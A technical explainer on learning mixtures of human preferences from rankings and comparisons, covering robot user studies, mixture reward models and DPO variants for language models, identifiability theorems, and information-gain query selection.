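| Test bed | Single-reward baseline | Two rewards | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander (24 people) | −8.23 | −5.91 | 0.0000006 |
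| Fetch robot (13 pairs) | −5.21 | −4.70 | 0.11 |

A model that gave all 720 possible orders the same probability would score −6.58. On LunarLander, the baseline scored worse than this, while the mixture made a typical ranking about twice as probable as uniform guessing would. On the Fetch robot, both models scored better than uniform guessing, and the difference between them could be due to chance.

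The baseline is weak, however. It adds up the features of the top trajectory in each ranking, scales the total to length 1 and uses the result as the reward weights. This ignores the order of the other five trajectories and cannot adjust for how consistently people answer. A single Plackett-Luce reward fitted to the full rankings would have been a fairer comparison. Without one, it is unclear how much of the LunarLander gap comes from having two rewards and how much from using the data better.

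### Five modes, and the wrong number of modes

To test more than two modes, Myers and colleagues simulated 250 groups of five users. The users ranked sets of six trajectories from a pool of 1,110 artificial ones, each with three features. Ten trajectories were widely scattered, 100 lay closer to the average and 1,000 lay closer still. The full method predicted answers and recovered weights much better than versions that chose their questions in other ways. The test was demanding because the theory behind the method guarantees recovery of only two modes from rankings of six.

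They then kept the five users but varied M, the number of modes given to the learner. Over 100 runs, models with M = 5 and M = 7 predicted new rankings best, and only M = 1 was significantly worse. Setting M too high seems to affect predictions little, because a surplus mode can duplicate another or take a tiny mixing weight.

However, a model can predict well even if its learned modes do not correspond to real groups. The model with three modes was not significantly worse than the one with five, although three modes cannot represent five users' rewards separately. Myers and colleagues did not compare the feature weights in this test, because their error measure requires the learned and true numbers of modes to match.

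The result also weakens their suggestion for finding M, which is to fit the model with several values and see which works best. In their test, that procedure would clearly have ruled out a single mode but might have selected three, five or seven. The difference may not matter for a robot that only needs to predict what people will prefer, but it matters more if someone wants to count the groups among its users or describe what each group wants.

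The designer also has to choose the features in advance. If users disagree about something that no feature records, such as how close the arm passes to their face, the model either treats the disagreement as noise or attributes it to features that correlate with it. Adding modes cannot fix this, since every mode uses the same features. In a kitchen with 351 recorded runs, a designer can go through the likely disagreements and write features for them. That is much harder for text, where people can object to an answer for many reasons.

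### From robots to language models

Since 2025, several groups have fitted mixtures of preferences to language models, where the network supplies the features. They have mostly replaced sampling with expectation-maximisation (EM), because running Metropolis-Hastings over a network's millions of parameters is impractical.

EM alternates between estimating the chance that each ranking came from each mode and refitting the rewards and mixing weights. The table of shelf rankings above shows the first step. Suppose the data are two rankings of top, middle, bottom and one of bottom, middle, top. With the rewards and mixing weights from that example, the chances that they came from mode 1 are 0.97, 0.97 and 0.07. The new mixing weight for mode 1 is the average of these, 0.67. EM then refits mode 1's reward to all three rankings, counting each in proportion to its chance of having come from mode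 1, and does the same for mode 2. It repeats both steps until the rewards and mixing weights stop changing. EM gives a single estimate with no measure of uncertainty, and a bad starting point can lead to a bad estimate.

EM can also sort people instead of answers. The algorithm in *The Sign Estimator* (2025) puts all of a user's comparisons into whichever cluster fits them best, refits the clusters and repeats. This helps when each answer is a single comparison. In the shelf example, one choice of top over bottom puts the chance of mode 1 at 0.92, but three such choices from the same person put it at 0.998. The algorithm fails when one person has two modes, as does any method that sorts by person.

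#### Mixing weights that depend on the request

Myers and colleagues use the same mixing weights for every query. In *MiCRo*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025) let the weights depend on a user's request to a chatbot. A small network, the router, takes the request as input and sets the weights. The model is otherwise close to the robot version, and each mode is a linear reward on top of features from a frozen network of 3 billion parameters. Training penalises uneven weights so that one mode does not dominate.

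They trained the model on pairs of chatbot responses from two datasets, HelpSteer2 and RPR, which together score responses on 14 criteria, such as verbosity, humour and scientific rigour. They pooled the comparisons and removed the labels showing which criterion each one used. They then trained the router further on 50 examples per criterion, in which the request stated what the user cared about.

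| Test set | Single reward | Mixture with fixed weights | Mixture with router |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 76.3% | 76.0% | 78.3% |
| RPR | 65.9% | 78.4% | 82.2% |

The figures are average accuracies at picking the preferred response. On HelpSteer2, the mixture beat the single reward only with the router, by two points. The 16-point gain on RPR depends heavily on the training data. When Shen and colleagues trained the models on a much larger collection of preferences and tested them on RPR, the single reward reached 80.0% and the mixture with a router 81.1%.

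They also prove that a single Bradley-Terry reward has an error that no amount of data can remove and that grows as the groups' preferences move apart. The error comes from not knowing which group is answering, so a mixture without that information has it too. In the hall example, a single reward matched every pooled frequency exactly, and no mixture could have predicted an anonymous answer better. However, the mixture provides separate rewards to choose from once something, such as the wording of a request, shows which one applies.

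Nobody checks in advance what the learned rewards will favour, and Shen and colleagues warn that some may encode harmful preferences. They suggest testing each reward on safety datasets and disabling any that gives unusually high scores to rejected responses.

#### Mix-DPO and MoE-DPO

Many developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model directly on comparisons. The reward is then implicit, and an answer's reward is proportional to how much training has raised its log probability relative to the original model. *Mix- and MoE-DPO* (Bohne, Polak and colleagues, 2025) extends this to a mixture by training several policies, each with its own implicit reward, using a form of EM. Mix-DPO uses the same mixing weights for all requests, while MoE-DPO sets them from the request. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* compares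 the output of such methods to a committee, which still needs a rule for deciding whose behaviour to use.

Bohne and colleagues tested Mix-DPO with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, which they trained to write film reviews. The comparisons came from three automatic scores, for positive sentiment, informativeness and grammar. Mix-DPO scored higher than ordinary DPO on sentiment (0.654 against 0.610) and grammar (0.241 against 0.216), but lower on informativeness (0.326 against 0.363).

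The three components also did little to sort the comparisons by type. All the mixing weights began at one third, and the components' average weights on comparisons of their own type ended at about 0.31, 0.34 and 0.35. This is very close to an even split, although Bohne and colleagues describe it as clear separation. The components did learn to write differently, with sentiment scores from 0.616 to 0.720, even though the training did not identify which score each comparison reflected.

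Bohne and colleagues combined film reviews with book reviews for MoE-DPO. The average sentiment score rose from 0.603 to 0.639 for films and from 0.648 to 0.734 for books. But the same sentiment function scored both kinds of review, and they had already used the labels to train the router to tell films from books. The gain therefore shows the benefit of specialising by subject, and has little bearing on people who want different things from the same review.

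#### Rankings again

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) return to rankings in *MoPLEx* and fit a mixture of Plackett-Luce models built on a language model with 0.6 billion parameters. Each mode is a small set of adjustments to the shared network. Their first dataset, UltraFeedback, ranks four responses to each request by four criteria, including honesty and helpfulness. They kept only the cases where the criteria gave different orders. The second, Persona, compares two responses at a time according to 12 user profiles that differ in age, sex and race.

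They lengthen each ranking because short ones reveal little about the modes. To do this, they have the original language model write more responses and place these, in no particular order, below the ones already ranked. This placement is an approximation, as 81% of the new responses scored below the existing ones under models trained on each UltraFeedback criterion. To limit the extra computing that longer rankings need, they run the network on only a few responses and estimate the other scores from the slope of the reward around those few.

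| | Sorting, UltraFeedback | Sorting, Persona | Ranking, UltraFeedback | Ranking, Persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoPLEx | 70.9% | 57.1% | 75.0% | 76.4% |
| Best mixture fitted to pairs | 27.2% | 19.6% | 60.6% | 53.2% |
| Best single model | n/a | n/a | 63.3% | 57.7% |
| Random guessing | about 25% | about 8% | 50% | 50% |

"Sorting" is the share of rankings that a method assigned to the right criterion or profile, and "ranking" is the share of pairs that it put in the right order. Li and colleagues also removed parts of their method one at a time on UltraFeedback. Ranking accuracy fell from 75.0% to 65.5% with a single reward instead of a mixture, to 70.7% without the extra responses, and to 71.6% with the rankings broken up into pairs. The mixture therefore contributed most. The version with pairs still did far better than the rival mixtures, so full rankings can explain only part of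 MoPLEx's lead over them.

On truthfulness, MoPLEx did worse than the best single model, putting 70.5% of pairs in the right order compared with 74.5%. Li and colleagues also set the number of modes to the known number of criteria or profiles. On Persona, using more than 12 modes brought no significant improvement, which is more encouraging for finding the number of modes, M, by trial than the robot experiment was. But the 12 profiles were built into the data, and a real population may not divide into any particular number of types.

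The other mixtures included the method of Shen and colleagues, which had outperformed a single reward in its developers' tests but in this comparison ranked responses less accurately than the best single model on both datasets. On Persona, all three mixtures fitted to pairs did worse than ordinary DPO with one policy, and on UltraFeedback they sorted the rankings barely better than chance.

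## Can the separate rewards be recovered from the data at all?

The rival mixtures that barely beat chance at sorting the UltraFeedback rankings were trained on pairs. Their training may have gone badly, or the pairs may not have contained enough information to tell the modes apart. If the pairs lacked that information, no algorithm could have done better, even with unlimited pairs.

A model is identifiable if only one set of parameters could have produced the observed probabilities of the answers. When a mixture is not identifiable, two populations that want different things can give exactly the same answers. Swapping the labels of two modes, called label switching, does not count as a different set of parameters.

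### Two populations with the same answers

Suppose everyone gives the middle and bottom shelves a reward of 0, and only the reward of the top shelf differs between people. Here are two invented populations, each with two modes.

| Mode | Share | Reward of top shelf | Top ranked first | Top ranked second | Top ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population A, mode 1 | 20% | −0.69 | 20.0% | 26.7% | 53.3% |
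| Population A, mode 2 | 80% | 1.10 | 60.0% | 30.0% | 10.0% |
| **All of A** | | | **52.0%** | **29.3%** | **18.7%** |
| Population B, mode 1 | 70% | 0.29 | 40.0% | 34.3% | 25.7% |
| Population B, mode 2 | 30% | 2.08 | 80.0% | 17.8% | 2.2% |
| **All of B** | | | **52.0%** | **29.3%** | **18.7%** |

In population A, a fifth of the users would rather keep the banana off the top shelf, while in population B everyone likes the top shelf best. But each of the six orders is as common in one population as in the other, so a robot could not tell which population it was working for, even from a million rankings.

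The example follows a construction from *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (Zhao, Piech and Xia, 2016), which proves that when everyone ranks the same K items, a mixture of M modes is not identifiable if M ≥ (K + 1)/2. The bound comes from counting unknowns. If all the items except one are tied, the data determine only how often the odd item takes each of the K positions. These frequencies add up to 1, so only K − 1 of them are independent. The mixture has 2M − 1 unknowns, made up of M rewards for the odd item and M − 1 free mixing weights. When M ≥ (K + 1)/2, there are more unknowns than independent frequencies.

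Counting alone is not a proof, because the extra solutions might need negative mixing weights. Zhao and colleagues take any 2M different values for the odd item's chance of coming first and give a formula for 2M coefficients that make the ranking probabilities cancel. When the values are sorted, their coefficients alternate in sign, so the positive ones make up one valid mixture and the negative ones another. In the shelf example, population A has the values 0.2 and 0.6, and population B has 0.4 and 0.8.

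Gormley and Murphy fitted four modes to votes from an Irish election with five candidates and interpreted the modes as voting blocs. By the theorem, four modes over five items are not identifiable, so Zhao and colleagues warned that a different set of blocs might explain the votes equally well. They did not show that such a set exists, but they thought that anyone describing the blocs should discuss whether they are unique.

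### How many modes a ranking can support

Two modes are always identifiable from rankings of four or more items, as long as the modes differ and both have a positive share. Zhao and colleagues prove this by contradiction. If two different mixtures gave the same ranking probabilities, some weighted sum of the ranking probabilities of up to four different modes, with nonzero weights, would equal zero for every ranking. In the simplest case, four different numbers would all have to solve the same cubic equation, which has at most three solutions.

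For more modes, they prove a weaker property. A model is generically identifiable if the parameters for which it fails have measure zero, like a line drawn on a sheet of paper. Someone who picked parameters at random from a continuous distribution would have no chance of hitting one. With K ≥ 6 items, a mixture is generically identifiable if

M ≤ ⌊(K − 2)/2⌋!

The brackets mean rounding down, and the exclamation mark is a factorial.

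| Items ranked (K) | Generically identifiable, by the theorem | Failure cases exist |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | up to 2 modes | from 4 modes |
| 8 | up to 6 modes | from 5 modes |
| 10 | up to 24 modes | from 6 modes |

With eight items and six modes, both results apply, so failure cases exist but have measure zero. Neither theorem covers three modes over six items, but Zhao and colleagues conjecture that such a mixture is always identifiable.

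The proof of the generic result divides the items into three groups. Eight items make two groups of three and one of two, which have 6, 6 and 2 possible orders. Given a person's mode, the orders within the three groups are independent, because the Plackett-Luce model is equivalent to giving each item an independent random score and sorting by score. Each mode's probabilities for the three groups therefore multiply, and the mixture is a weighted sum of M such products.

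These sums fill a three-way table, with one direction for each group. A two-way table usually splits into a sum of products in many ways, but a three-way table often splits in only one. Zhao and colleagues use a theorem by Allman and others that guarantees a unique split, except on a set of measure zero, if the numbers of orders, each capped at M, add up to at least 2M + 2. For six modes over eight items, the sum is 6 + 6 + 2 = 14, exactly the minimum required.

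### From a fixed list to a library of clips

A robot's users rank only K trajectories from the library at a time, and which K they see can change with every query. Myers and colleagues therefore extended the generic theorem to queries of size K drawn from a larger set, with the same limit on M.

Their argument is by contradiction. If two different sets of parameters gave the same probabilities for every query, they would have to differ either in a mixing weight or in how much better some mode rates one trajectory than another. A difference in a mixing weight would appear in any query of K trajectories, and a difference in ratings would appear in any query that includes both of those trajectories. Two different mixtures would then give the same ranking probabilities on that query, which the theorem rules out. The learner must also match the modes from one query with those from the next, which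 it can do when the queries overlap and the modes rate the shared trajectories differently.

The number of shelves shown in each query matters more here than the number in the library. Even if the library had ten more shelves that tied with the middle and bottom ones, populations A and B would still give identical answers to every query that showed three shelves.

The theorem covers the user studies, which had two modes and rankings of six items. It does not cover the simulated test with five modes, which would have needed rankings of eight. Because the theorem gives only a sufficient condition, the test could still succeed with shorter rankings, but its success is evidence only about the particular rewards in the simulation. Myers and colleagues acknowledge that the longer rankings needed for many modes might take people too long.

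The generic theorem also may not cover rewards that are linear in a few features. It allows each item to have any score and holds outside a thin set of exceptions. Linear rewards may produce only a thin set of scores, which could lie partly or wholly within those exceptions. Six freely scored trajectories have five independent differences in reward, but the five-mode test had three features, so each mode's five differences depended on only three weights. A theorem that holds for "almost all scores" therefore may not apply to any of the scores that the model could produce.

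LunarLander has eight features and Fetch has 13, which is enough for the features of six trajectories to differ in five independent ways. If they do, suitable weights can produce any five score differences between the trajectories, so a result that holds for almost all scores also holds for almost all weights. With two modes this condition is unnecessary, because the result for four or more items has no exceptions.

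### Are pairwise comparisons enough?

Myers and colleagues inferred from the theorems of Zhao et al. that extending comparison-based methods to several rewards "is not possible", meaning that it fails in some cases. The theorems rule out recovering two rewards when there are only two items. But a robot can ask about many different pairs, and perhaps only one mixture fits all the answers together.

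In the hall example, pairwise comparisons can reveal that users disagree even though nobody recorded who gave which answer. A single reward matched all the pooled answers when the positions were −1, 0 and 1, but it no longer does when a position two metres to the right is added. Users pick the middle over one metre right 61.1% of the time, and one metre right over two metres right 86.2% of the time. If they all had the same reward function, they would pick the middle over two metres right 90.8% of the time. They actually do so 75.0% of the time, because right-hand users like those two positions equally.

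Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models*, settled the question for two modes. They proved that a mixture of two Bradley-Terry models over at least five items is generically identifiable from anonymous pairwise comparisons. The number five fits a simple count:

| Items | Pairs | Unknowns with two modes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 6 | 7 |
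| 5 | 10 | 9 |

Each pair of options gives one number, the share of people who prefer the first option. The unknowns are the reward differences between the options in both modes and one mixing weight.

Having more equations than unknowns does not guarantee a unique solution, so Zhang and colleagues turned the equations into polynomials. They proved that if such a system has at least two solutions almost everywhere, and exactly two at one suitable test point, it has exactly two almost everywhere. Here the two solutions are the true mixture and its relabelled copy. For the test point, they gave the five items scores (exponentials of rewards) of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in one mode and 1, 8, 9, 3 and 2 in the other, with mixing weights of 0.3 and 0.7. They used computer algebra to confirm that this point has exactly two solutions. Each extra item then adds equations that are linear in its two new scores.

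So pairs can be enough for two modes, and "not possible" is too strong. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether pairs are enough for more than two. Their theorem is compatible with the proof by Shirali and colleagues that anonymous answers cannot reveal the average reward, because the proof allows any population, while the theorem allows only two modes.

The exceptions matter for linear rewards, however. Suppose there are five shelves and the only feature is whether the robot used the top one. The other four shelves then tie for everybody, and every informative pair has the same win rate. That one number cannot determine three unknowns, the two reward weights and the mixing weight. The theorem covers almost all scores for five items, but every population this model can describe is one of the exceptions, so pairs fail to identify the modes.

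### The favourite of three

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) reach a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*. They argue that pairwise comparisons are fundamentally insufficient and that people should choose among three options instead.

Their counterexample is a population in which half the people have weights w and the other half have weights −w. If someone in the first half prefers A to B with probability 0.8, someone in the second half does so with probability 0.2, and the average is 0.5. The average is the same for every pair, whatever w is, so the population gives the same anonymous answers as one in which nobody has any preference.

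The problem also arises when the split is uneven. If 60% of people have weights w and 40% have −w, their pooled answers match those of a population in which 20% have weights w and 80% are indifferent. In general, anonymous pairs show only how much more common each set of weights is than its exact opposite.

Choices among three options can show that a population is divided when choices between two cannot. Suppose B and C are worth the same to everyone, and A is worth 2 more than either to half the people and 2 less to the other half. Between A and B, the population splits evenly, just as it would if nobody had a preference. Among all three, people who prefer A choose it 78.7% of the time and the rest choose it 6.3% of the time, so A gets 42.5% of choices overall, compared with 33.3% if nobody had a preference. A's share is higher because the people who prefer it concentrate their choices on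 it, while the rest divide theirs between B and C.

Chidambaram and colleagues use a theorem that the econometrician Jeremy Fox and others published in 2012. It says that one choice from three options per person, from unlimited people, is enough to identify the whole distribution of weights in the population. There can be any number of modes, or a continuous range of preferences. The theorem has three main conditions:

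- The distribution must not have such heavy tails that its averages of higher and higher powers grow too fast. Any finite set of modes meets this condition.
- The features must vary freely in every direction around zero. A fixed library of 351 robot runs does not strictly allow this.
- The options that people see must be unrelated to their weights. This can fail with a chatbot, since what people ask about may depend on what they want.

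Zhang et al. and Chidambaram et al. can both be right because Zhang et al. prove uniqueness only for almost all pairs of modes, while Chidambaram et al. want a guarantee for every distribution of weights. Two exactly opposite modes with equal shares are an exception to Zhang et al.'s theorem. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) assumes even less. It considers each question separately, with no model of how a person's answers to different questions are related. An even split could then mean that everyone is indifferent, that there are two firm camps, or that people would rather not choose. Separating noise from lasting disagreement requires extra data, such as repeated questions.

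| Result | Answers | Allowed populations | Rewards | Identifiable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Pairs | Two modes | Any score for each of at least five items | Yes, for almost all scores |
| Chidambaram and colleagues | Pairs | Any distribution of weights | Linear in the features | No |
| Chidambaram and colleagues, using Fox's theorem | Favourite of three | Any distribution without very heavy tails | Linear in freely varying features | Yes |
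| Saravanan and colleagues | Pairs, one question at a time | Any | No assumption | Only the overall preference |

A designer who is confident that there are two modes can therefore learn from pairs in principle, but one who doesn't know the number of modes has good reason to ask for more than pairs.

Chidambaram and colleagues also tested the idea on three artificial personalities. Each simulated user answered once, choosing the most fitting of two or three phrases. The first two personalities, each held by 30% of users, had exactly opposite weights, so choices between two phrases could not reveal them. The researchers trained several language models with a form of expectation-maximisation and scored each personality by the model that suited it best.

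| Training | Personality 1 | Personality 2 (opposite of 1) | Personality 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture, choices from two | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| Mixture, choices from three | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Separate models, personalities known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

The figures are accuracies at predicting choices. Adding a third option improved accuracy for the two opposite personalities, as the theory predicts, and slightly reduced it for the third personality. But the gains are small compared with the remaining gap to the models trained with known personalities. A choice from three options also carries more information than a choice from two, so some of the improvement might have come from having more data.

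### Linked judgements

The main advantage of a ranking is that it links several judgements by one person, and a choice from three options does this too. Choosing A from A, B and C shows that the same person prefers A to both B and C, whereas two anonymous comparisons with those results may have come from people in different modes.

Linking each person's answers can reveal differences that overall win rates hide. Suppose half of the users choose A over B and C over D, each with probability 0.88, and the other half make each of these choices with probability 0.12. Across the population, A and C each win half of their comparisons, as they would if everyone were indifferent. But if each person answers both questions, 39.4% choose both A and C, compared with 25% in an indifferent population.

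For two modes and six items, the proof by Zhao et al. splits the items into three groups of two, so it uses only three of the fifteen comparisons in each ranking. Three is the fewest that could work in this way. Three yes-or-no answers have eight possible combinations, whose frequencies give seven independent numbers, matching the mixture's seven unknowns (three probabilities for each mode and one mixing weight). Zhang and colleagues describe the link between comparisons from the same ranking as the extra information that earlier proofs relied on. They had to use algebraic geometry because anonymous pairs lack this link.

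A learner can therefore use pairwise comparisons if it records which ones belong together. Myers and colleagues suggest building each ranking from several comparisons, or having the person repeatedly pick the best remaining option. Either way, the person must stay in the same mode throughout each ranking. The LunarLander participants did this, although they switched modes between rankings.

If a person's mode stays fixed, enough comparisons from that person can identify their reward without data from other people. Chidambaram and colleagues show that the comparisons must differ in at least as many independent ways as there are features, and that the learner must know how likely the person is to choose each option. That may be feasible with a handful of features, but LLaMA 7B describes each response with 4,096 numbers, which would require at least 4,096 different comparisons per person.

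*Uncertainty Quantification for Ranking with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) allows each user a separate preference function but assumes that a few hidden features describe every item. Everyone's scores can then be estimated together, with each user's answers informing the estimates for others, so each user needs to give substantially fewer answers. Each answer must still be labelled with the user who gave it. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) instead proposes recording how long people take to choose, which adds information to each answer.

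### What remains ambiguous within each mode

Even when a mixture is identifiable, the data may not fully determine the reward within each mode. The guarantee from Myers and colleagues covers the rewards of the trajectories in the library, apart from a constant that can differ between modes, but not the feature weights. If every recorded flight burned the same amount of fuel, any weight on fuel would fit the rankings equally well. The learned rewards could then be correct for every flight in the library but badly wrong for a new flight that burned more fuel.

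The difficulty of telling carefulness from strength of feeling also matters more with several modes. If the learned reward gap between two shelves is 2 in one mode and 1 in the other, a designer who wants to average the groups' rewards has to decide whether the first group cares twice as much or just makes fewer mistakes, and more rankings of the same kind will not help.

### From unlimited answers to fifteen

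All of these theorems assume that the learner knows the exact probability of every answer, as it would with unlimited data. Zhang and colleagues state that they do not consider how many answers or how much computing time would be needed. Identifiability makes it possible for an estimate to approach the truth as data accumulate. Zhao and colleagues give one such method for two modes over four items. It matches the frequencies of 20 events, such as each item coming first. They prove that its estimates converge on the true parameters, but convergence can be slow.

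Populations A and B show how slow recovering the rewards can be. If we add a fourth shelf that ties with the middle and bottom ones, and ask people to rank all four, the two populations now give different answers, as the theorem for two modes implies. But the top shelf comes first 42.9% of the time in population A and 43.4% in population B, and no position differs by more than 1.5 percentage points. The table shows roughly how many rankings a learner needs to tell A from B with a 5% chance of error in either direction.

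| Shelves in each ranking | Rankings needed |
|---|---|
| 3 | No number is enough |
| 4 | About 4,500 |
| 6 | About 1,000 |

Telling the learner that the population is either A or B makes this test easier, but the two populations were chosen to look alike, which makes them unusually hard to distinguish. When preferences differ sharply, far fewer answers can be enough. For example, about 80 rankings of three shelves can distinguish people with no preferences from a population in which half rank the shelves top, middle, bottom and half rank them in reverse.

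The participants in the robot studies gave 15 rankings for each method. With so few rankings, two quite different mixtures can fit almost equally well even if the model is identifiable, so the prior strongly influences which one the learner favours.

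## Which questions should people be asked, and how much does choosing them well save?

The choice of clips matters when there are only fifteen rankings to learn from. People rank six nearly identical clips almost at random, but how someone ranks six sharply different clips can show which mode they are in. The main constraint is people's time. Each LunarLander participant in the study by Myers and colleagues ranked 40 sets of six clips, and few volunteers would stay for ten times as many. A computer can examine hundreds of possible questions between answers.

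Answering a question can be unpleasant as well as time-consuming. Bıyık describes a study in which three people tried different gaits in a motorised exoskeleton and graded how each gait felt. The 30 trials used for learning covered less than 2% of the library of 1,750 gaits. A badly chosen gait could make the wearer feel unsafe, so the algorithm avoided gaits that it predicted the wearer would grade "very bad".

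### Why nobody plans the whole interview

The 351 Fetch clips can be combined into about 2.5 trillion sets of six. A complete plan would also need a follow-up for every possible answer, which means 720 second questions and 518,400 third ones. Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, note that finding the plan that needs the fewest questions is NP-hard, meaning that a fast algorithm for it would also solve a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast algorithm. Even guaranteeing a plan within a fixed multiple of that minimum is NP-hard.

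Myers and colleagues cite a different work for this, Ailon's *An Active Learning Algorithm for Ranking from Pairwise Preferences* (2010). Ailon describes as NP-hard the problem of ordering n items to contradict as few comparisons as possible when all the comparisons are already known. His main result is that an algorithm that chooses its pairs as it goes can do almost as well as one given all n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, and the number it needs grows only slightly faster than n.

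Since nobody can compute the best plan, Myers and colleagues choose questions greedily. After each answer, they look for the most informative next question and ignore what might come after it.

### Information gain

The standard measure of uncertainty is entropy, which for a set of possibilities with probabilities p is −Σ p log₂ p. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and a certainty has an entropy of zero. The information gain of a question Q is the expected fall in the entropy of Θ, the list of all the feature weights and mixing weights, when the learner hears the answer x:

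Gain(Q) = H(Θ) − E[H(Θ | x, Q)]

This is hard to compute directly, because it requires a new posterior for every possible answer. But an entropy is just an average of logarithms, so the difference is

Gain(Q) = E[log₂ (P(θ | x, Q) / P(θ))]

The average runs over parameters θ drawn from the current posterior and answers x that people with those parameters would give. By Bayes' rule, the ratio inside the logarithm equals P(x | Q, θ) / P(x | Q), so

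Gain(Q) = E[log₂ (P(x | Q, θ) / P(x | Q))] = H(x | Q) − E[H(x | Q, θ)]

Everything here is now a probability of an answer, which the mixture model supplies.

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, had used this objective for a single reward. They interpreted the first term on the right as the robot's uncertainty about what the person will answer, and the second as the person's own uncertainty. A good question therefore has an answer that the robot can't predict but the person can easily give. For example, if a robot knows only that someone's favourite speed is between 0 and 10 metres per second, asking them to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 would halve the range, but nobody can see the difference between those speeds.

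Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely. Under one, people answer "first" to a certain question with probability 0.9, and under the other with probability 0.1. Overall, "first" and "second" are equally likely, so the robot's uncertainty about the answer is 1 bit. Under either hypothesis the person's uncertainty is 0.47 bits, which leaves a gain of 0.53 bits. If people would answer at random under both hypotheses, both uncertainties are 1 bit and the gain is zero.

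With several modes, the second term also includes the uncertainty about which mode will answer. Suppose a robot is trying to tell a population with no preferences from one in which half the people rank the shelves top, middle, bottom and the other half rank them in reverse. Any single comparison between two shelves splits both populations evenly, so its gain is zero, however strongly each person feels. With the rewards of 2, 1 and 0 from the earlier examples, one ranking of all three shelves has a gain of only about 0.02 bits, but the objective correctly gives it a higher score than any single comparison.

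### Searching trillions of questions

The exact average covers every possible θ and all 720 orders. Myers and colleagues estimate it from the 100 posterior samples that their short Metropolis-Hastings chains provide. For each sample θᵢ they simulate one ranking xᵢ, and then compute

Gain(Q) ≈ (1/N) Σᵢ log₂ [P(xᵢ | Q, θᵢ) / ((1/N) Σⱼ P(xᵢ | Q, θⱼ))]

With N = 100, this estimate takes 10,000 ranking probabilities per question, compared with 72,000 for going through every order of the six clips. The estimate can never exceed log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, because the denominator includes the term for θᵢ itself. A set of six clips worth more than that would look no better than one worth 6.6 bits.

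Myers and colleagues look for a question with a high estimate using simulated annealing, a search method that sometimes accepts a worse option to avoid getting stuck. The search starts from a set of six clips and repeatedly proposes swapping one for another from the library. It always accepts an improvement, and it accepts a worse set with a probability that depends on how much worse the set is and on a "temperature", which starts at 10 and falls by 10% at each step. Under the usual acceptance rule, a set worth 0.1 bits less has an even chance of acceptance at the start and almost none by the end. They run 10 searches of 30 steps each and keep the best set found, so the person answers the best of about 300 candidates out of trillions of possible sets.

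### Why volume removal picks hard questions

Before information gain, a common objective in robotics was volume removal. When an answer arrives, the learner multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability of that answer under it. The total then falls from 1 to P(x | Q), and volume removal picks the question with the largest expected fall:

Volume(Q) = 1 − Σ_x P(x | Q)²

This formula uses only the overall probability of each answer. In the example with two hypotheses, "first" and "second" each have an overall probability of one half for both questions, so each question scores 1 − (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5. Volume removal therefore gives both questions the same score, although one provides 0.53 bits of information and the other provides none.

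It can even reverse the order. Suppose a robot has already learned two modes. The first gives the top, middle and bottom shelves rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and the second gives them 0, 1 and 2. The first mode covers 60% of people, and the robot has to work out which mode a new user is in.

| Question | Information gain | Volume removed |
|---|---|---|
| Top or bottom shelf? | 0.46 bits | 0.488 |
| Top or middle shelf? | 0.15 bits | 0.496 |
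| Two copies of the same clip | 0 bits | 0.500 |

Bıyık and colleagues prove that a question whose options are all identical always achieves the highest possible volume score. They argue that the method of maximizing this score worked in practice only because its search usually got stuck on some other question before finding this one. Maximizing the score would be reasonable if people never made mistakes, because an even split of the answers would then also eliminate the most hypotheses.

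A user study also compared the two methods, using one reward per person. Fifteen participants answered questions about a simulated car and the Tosser robot, and twelve about a Fetch robot. Each answered 15 questions from each method without knowing which method had chosen them. Participants rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they were significantly more often unable to tell the clips apart when volume removal chose the questions, and they preferred the final behaviour learned with information gain.

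### What greedy choice can miss

For some objectives, greedy choice is guaranteed to achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of the best possible result. The guarantee requires diminishing returns, meaning that a question never becomes more valuable after other answers have come in. Bıyık and colleagues claimed a guarantee of this kind for information gain. Myers and colleagues, two of whom also worked on that paper, say it holds only if the robot picks all its questions before hearing any answers.

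For example, a robot might be 90% sure that a user is of type A and give types B and C a 5% chance each. A question that separates C from the other two would provide 0.29 bits of information on average. If the robot then learns that the user is not of type A, the same question would provide one bit.

Golovin and colleagues give an example in which a greedy learner takes more than 250 tests on average, although ten are enough. The example has 1,024 hypotheses in 512 pairs, and the learner only has to identify the correct pair. One test shows whether the truth is the first or second member of its pair, which doesn't by itself help identify the pair. Nine further tests are coded so that they are useless without that answer, but with it each of them halves the remaining pairs. None of the ten tests offers any gain on its own, so the greedy learner checks the pairs one at a time instead.

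That learner counts only information about the pairs. Myers and colleagues count information about every parameter, and by that measure the opening test would provide a full bit, so the example does not apply directly to their method. It applies more closely to a robot that needs to learn only one thing, such as which mode a user is in. Volume removal does have diminishing returns, which guarantee that it removes a large amount of volume, but the experiments below suggest that removing volume is of little use.

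### When to stop asking

Bıyık and colleagues also give each question a penalty, in the same units as its information gain, and stop when no question's gain exceeds its penalty. If every question has a penalty of 0.3 bits, the robot in the table should ask about the top and bottom shelves but not about the top and middle ones. The penalty can reflect how long the question takes to answer or how hard it is to interpret.

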